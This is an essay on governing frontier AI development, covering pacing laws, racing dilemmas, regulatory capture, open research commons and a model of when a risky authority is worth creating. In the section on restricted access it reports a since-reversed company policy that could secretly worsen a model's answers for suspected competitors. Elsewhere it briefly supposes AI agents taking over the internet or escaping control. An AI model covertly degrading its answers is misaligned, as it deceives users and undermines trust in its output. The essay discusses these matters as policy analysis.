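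*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting the government block training as well as releases.

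Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much more in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits.

| Proposal | Who would gain power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Outside testers and the federal government | Test large models and block their release because of four dangers |
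| Employees' letter, July | Nobody yet | Develop tools for slowing AI down later |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside companies; companies and governments acting together | Inspect developers' work; agree on limits to the pace |
| Sanders and Casar, September | The federal government, with a new AI department | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |
| Amodei, November | The federal government | Impose a wait; block training or releases |

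None of these proposals had become law by early December. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) notes that AI legislation had largely stalled but that Democrats would take control of both houses of Congress in January.

A ban can leave officials with less discretion than a licensing system, even though it looks like the most drastic of these powers. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe. Officials who approve models case by case can favour their friends, which they can't do if they have to refuse everybody. Carlsmith also thinks an international body would struggle to approve models without sharing secret algorithms among its members, and that this sharing could centralise AI development. But a ban gives up the benefits of the technology it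 covers, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a precursor to superintelligence.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. People who distrust power have a particular reason to share this worry, because frightened legislators seldom give much thought to rights of appeal.

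### How much enforcement restraint needs

The authority may not have to be very strong. That depends on why developers race. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments racing to build superintelligence are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the others do. Made-up payoffs for one of two governments show the difference:

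| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives each government a better result whatever the other does, so neither will wait unless someone punishes racing. In the trust dilemma, suppose one government thinks the other will wait with probability *q*. It expects 4*q* from waiting and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from racing, so it should wait if *q* is more than two thirds. Inspectors who can confirm that the other side is waiting may then be enough, even if no one can force it to wait.

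Katzke and Futerman think racing alone is worth less than it seems. A government close to an overwhelming military advantage might provoke a frightened rival to attack, or lose control of its AI system. Even if neither happened, the few people in charge of the system might escape democratic control. But a government that felt sure of avoiding these dangers would still see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which looks doubtful now that companies sell the public models closely related to their most advanced ones.

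Companies are probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma than governments are, because a company that races while its rivals hold back wins their customers. So companies may need a law with penalties, even if governments could rely on inspecting each other.

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied instead on inspectors who have no army. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet protection also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb.

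AI may be harder to inspect than uranium. Advanced chips come from a very concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to regulate, but Carlsmith points out that better algorithms make any computing power that escapes control more dangerous. If, hypothetically, better algorithms halved the number of chips needed for a given ability every year, a system that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few enormous datacentres would eventually have to watch thousands of ordinary ones. Their power, narrow at first, could therefore become intrusive without any change in the law.

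### Capture and cartels

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Large companies often gain from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Amodei's June plan would exempt most small companies because it applies only above a threshold of computing power, but it would still cover a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic.

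Amodei's model, the Federal Aviation Administration, also shows how a regulator can become too close to an industry without anyone intending it. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the agency did, so it helped that more than one regulator could act.

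Amodei wants something similar inside the United States. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it obeyed regulations. Other checks would then remain if the federal agency were captured.

Sacks's objection is a reason to keep AI companies from writing their own rules, but leaving safety to the developers gives those companies even more power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning that Amodei announced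 the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which is a little evidence that investors didn't expect the company's restraint to hurt it much.

Others objected to the companies acting together at all. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published the same day, includes the complaint that the companies want antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". But two weeks earlier, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to work together. They thought that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent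 a catastrophe.

Antitrust law exists because people distrust concentrated private power. Companies that agree with each other to hold back their products leave customers with less choice, whatever their motives, and customers can't vote them out. This is a good argument against a private pact, but it doesn't apply to a waiting period that Congress imposes on every company, because voters can replace Congress and courts can review what it does.

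### Restricted access as a danger in itself

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risks of AI seriously but thinks people are trying to reduce them in a dangerous way. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a handful of companies now decide who may work with the most advanced models. He describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski mainly objected to the company assuming the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes, and Shklar thought about officials in the same way.

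Konwinski also makes the Popperian argument that safety comes from correcting errors, so more independent researchers should be able to look for them. He proposes a research commons with its own computing power, funded by governments, donors and companies, where scientists could work without joining a private laboratory. He does not support openness regardless of the consequences.

The commons would be a useful check on the companies, because its scientists could contradict them without fear of losing their jobs. It would not remove the need for decisions about access, since somebody would have to decide which experiments get scarce computing time and which results are too dangerous to publish. Spreading the technology itself more widely has another cost. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers giving everyone a powerful AI to protect their own interests,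 and warns that this would increase the risk of catastrophe from competition. (He would prefer to pause development.)

### Ball's narrow powers and Compact's reply

Dean Ball of OpenAI seeks a position between central control and complete dispersal of power. In August he wrote that a "small but serious category of risks" needs collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible". He pointed out that America's founders, who set powers against each other, did not want to scatter power as widely as possible. He thinks the balance is wrong if one company controls the economy or if any malicious person can easily harm millions.

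A narrow power can still be very strong, like a health officer's power to confine people with a deadly infection. A power to stop the training of an AI model is similar, because it concerns a single activity but could ruin a company. If a power can't be both narrow and modest, narrowness seems more important. A weak power may be useless, as a $1 million fine would be against a company that expects to earn billions. A strict limit on a strong power's purpose at least stops officials from using it for anything else.

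Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* challenges the assumption that leaving companies alone keeps power dispersed. It quotes Ball, who calls himself a classical liberal but says his conservative side distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world". Yet some industry leaders expect AI to leave many people permanently without work, and some expect it to make a world government possible. The essay argues that if they are right, a government that leaves AI companies alone is allowing such a project.

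Ball answered that he didn't expect a world government of this kind. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was largely "done to people rather than by them" and eventually made life better, though he granted that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because thousands of owners built the factories and no single one could have taken over the country. Governments also regulated the factories, as Britain did in 1833 when it limited children's working hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. Compact is right that doing nothing is also a policy, but the result is "top-down" only if one company or a few end up in control.

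### The singleton

The idea of world government that Compact refers to comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls it a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the global level. That agency could be a democratic world state, a dictator or a machine. He thought one AI project might get so far ahead of its competitors that it could create a singleton.

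A singleton, a single authority over the whole world, would be the most complete form of coordination. It would end the race by leaving no rivals, but no outside power could check it. It wouldn't have to be a tyranny, since a world parliament could have elections and courts, but if those failed, no other country could help. In a 1957 essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, Arendt called one sovereign power over the whole earth "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny", whatever form it took. She and Shklar had both escaped the Nazis by fleeing abroad, which would be impossible under a singleton.

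A testing law or a 90-day wait is very far from a singleton. An international body that had to approve every advance in AI would be closer, though only on one subject. But refusing to coordinate doesn't rule out a singleton, because the winner of an unrestricted race might become one without anybody's agreement.

### When a dangerous power is worth creating

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new authority would bring a benefit of 1 if officials used it properly and a loss of 99 if they abused it. If the probability of abuse is *p*, the authority's expected value is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99 = 1 − 100*p*. We should therefore refuse the authority if the probability of abuse is above 1 in 100, even if it would probably do good.

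That is a strong argument for caution, but it assumes that refusing costs nothing. Let *c* be the expected loss from not coordinating. Refusal is then worth −*c*, and the authority is the better choice if 1 − 100*p* is greater than −*c*, which means that *p* must be less than (1 + *c*)/100. Suppose the authority would make an AI disaster less likely, that the disaster would also cost 99, and that we can simply add up the losses:

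| Fall in the chance of disaster (percentage points) | Loss from refusing, *c* | Refuse if abuse is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.95 | 6% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.9% |

The size of the danger matters less here than how much of it the authority would remove. If the chance of disaster is 10% and the authority would lower it only to 9%, the threshold is 2%. The loss from refusing also includes any tyranny that an unrestricted race might produce.

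The formula can also justify accepting an authority that is certain to be abused. If someone rates the harm of the disaster at 10,000, lowering its chance by one percentage point makes *c* equal to 100, and the threshold rises to 101%. Berlin saw the same reasoning in people who would sacrifice any number of lives for a final harmony, and it is no safer when the goal is survival. But a permanent tyranny with superintelligent machines might be as bad as the disaster. If the harm of abuse is also 10,000, the threshold falls back to about 1%.

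The form of the authority changes these numbers. If officials have a 1 in 200 chance of abusing a power each year, the chance that they abuse it at some point is 9.5% over twenty years but only 1% over two. Congress could therefore let the power expire after two years unless it voted to renew it. If courts and voters could quickly undo an abuse, reducing its harm from 99 to 9, the threshold with no loss from refusing would rise from 1% to 10%. These are reasons to limit the authority to named dangers, give companies a right of appeal and let more than one regulator act. If two authorities would protect people equally well, preferring the one that is harder to abuse does not require knowing how dangerous AI is.

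Distrust of power is not enough to decide whether to create either of them. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. Sacks thinks such fears are overblown. Two people who distrust officials equally could reach opposite conclusions if one believes Amodei and the other Sacks, because they would put very different values on *c*.

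Somebody has to make that estimate, and both companies and governments have an interest in the answer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that the pace should be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both. The assembly would still depend on experts to tell it how dangerous the models are, and on governments to carry out its decision.

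Some powers would help settle the disagreement. Amodei's June plan would require companies to report serious incidents promptly and submit their largest models to outside tests. An official who can demand a test result but can't block a model has much less power to abuse, and the results might change Sacks's or Amodei's estimate.
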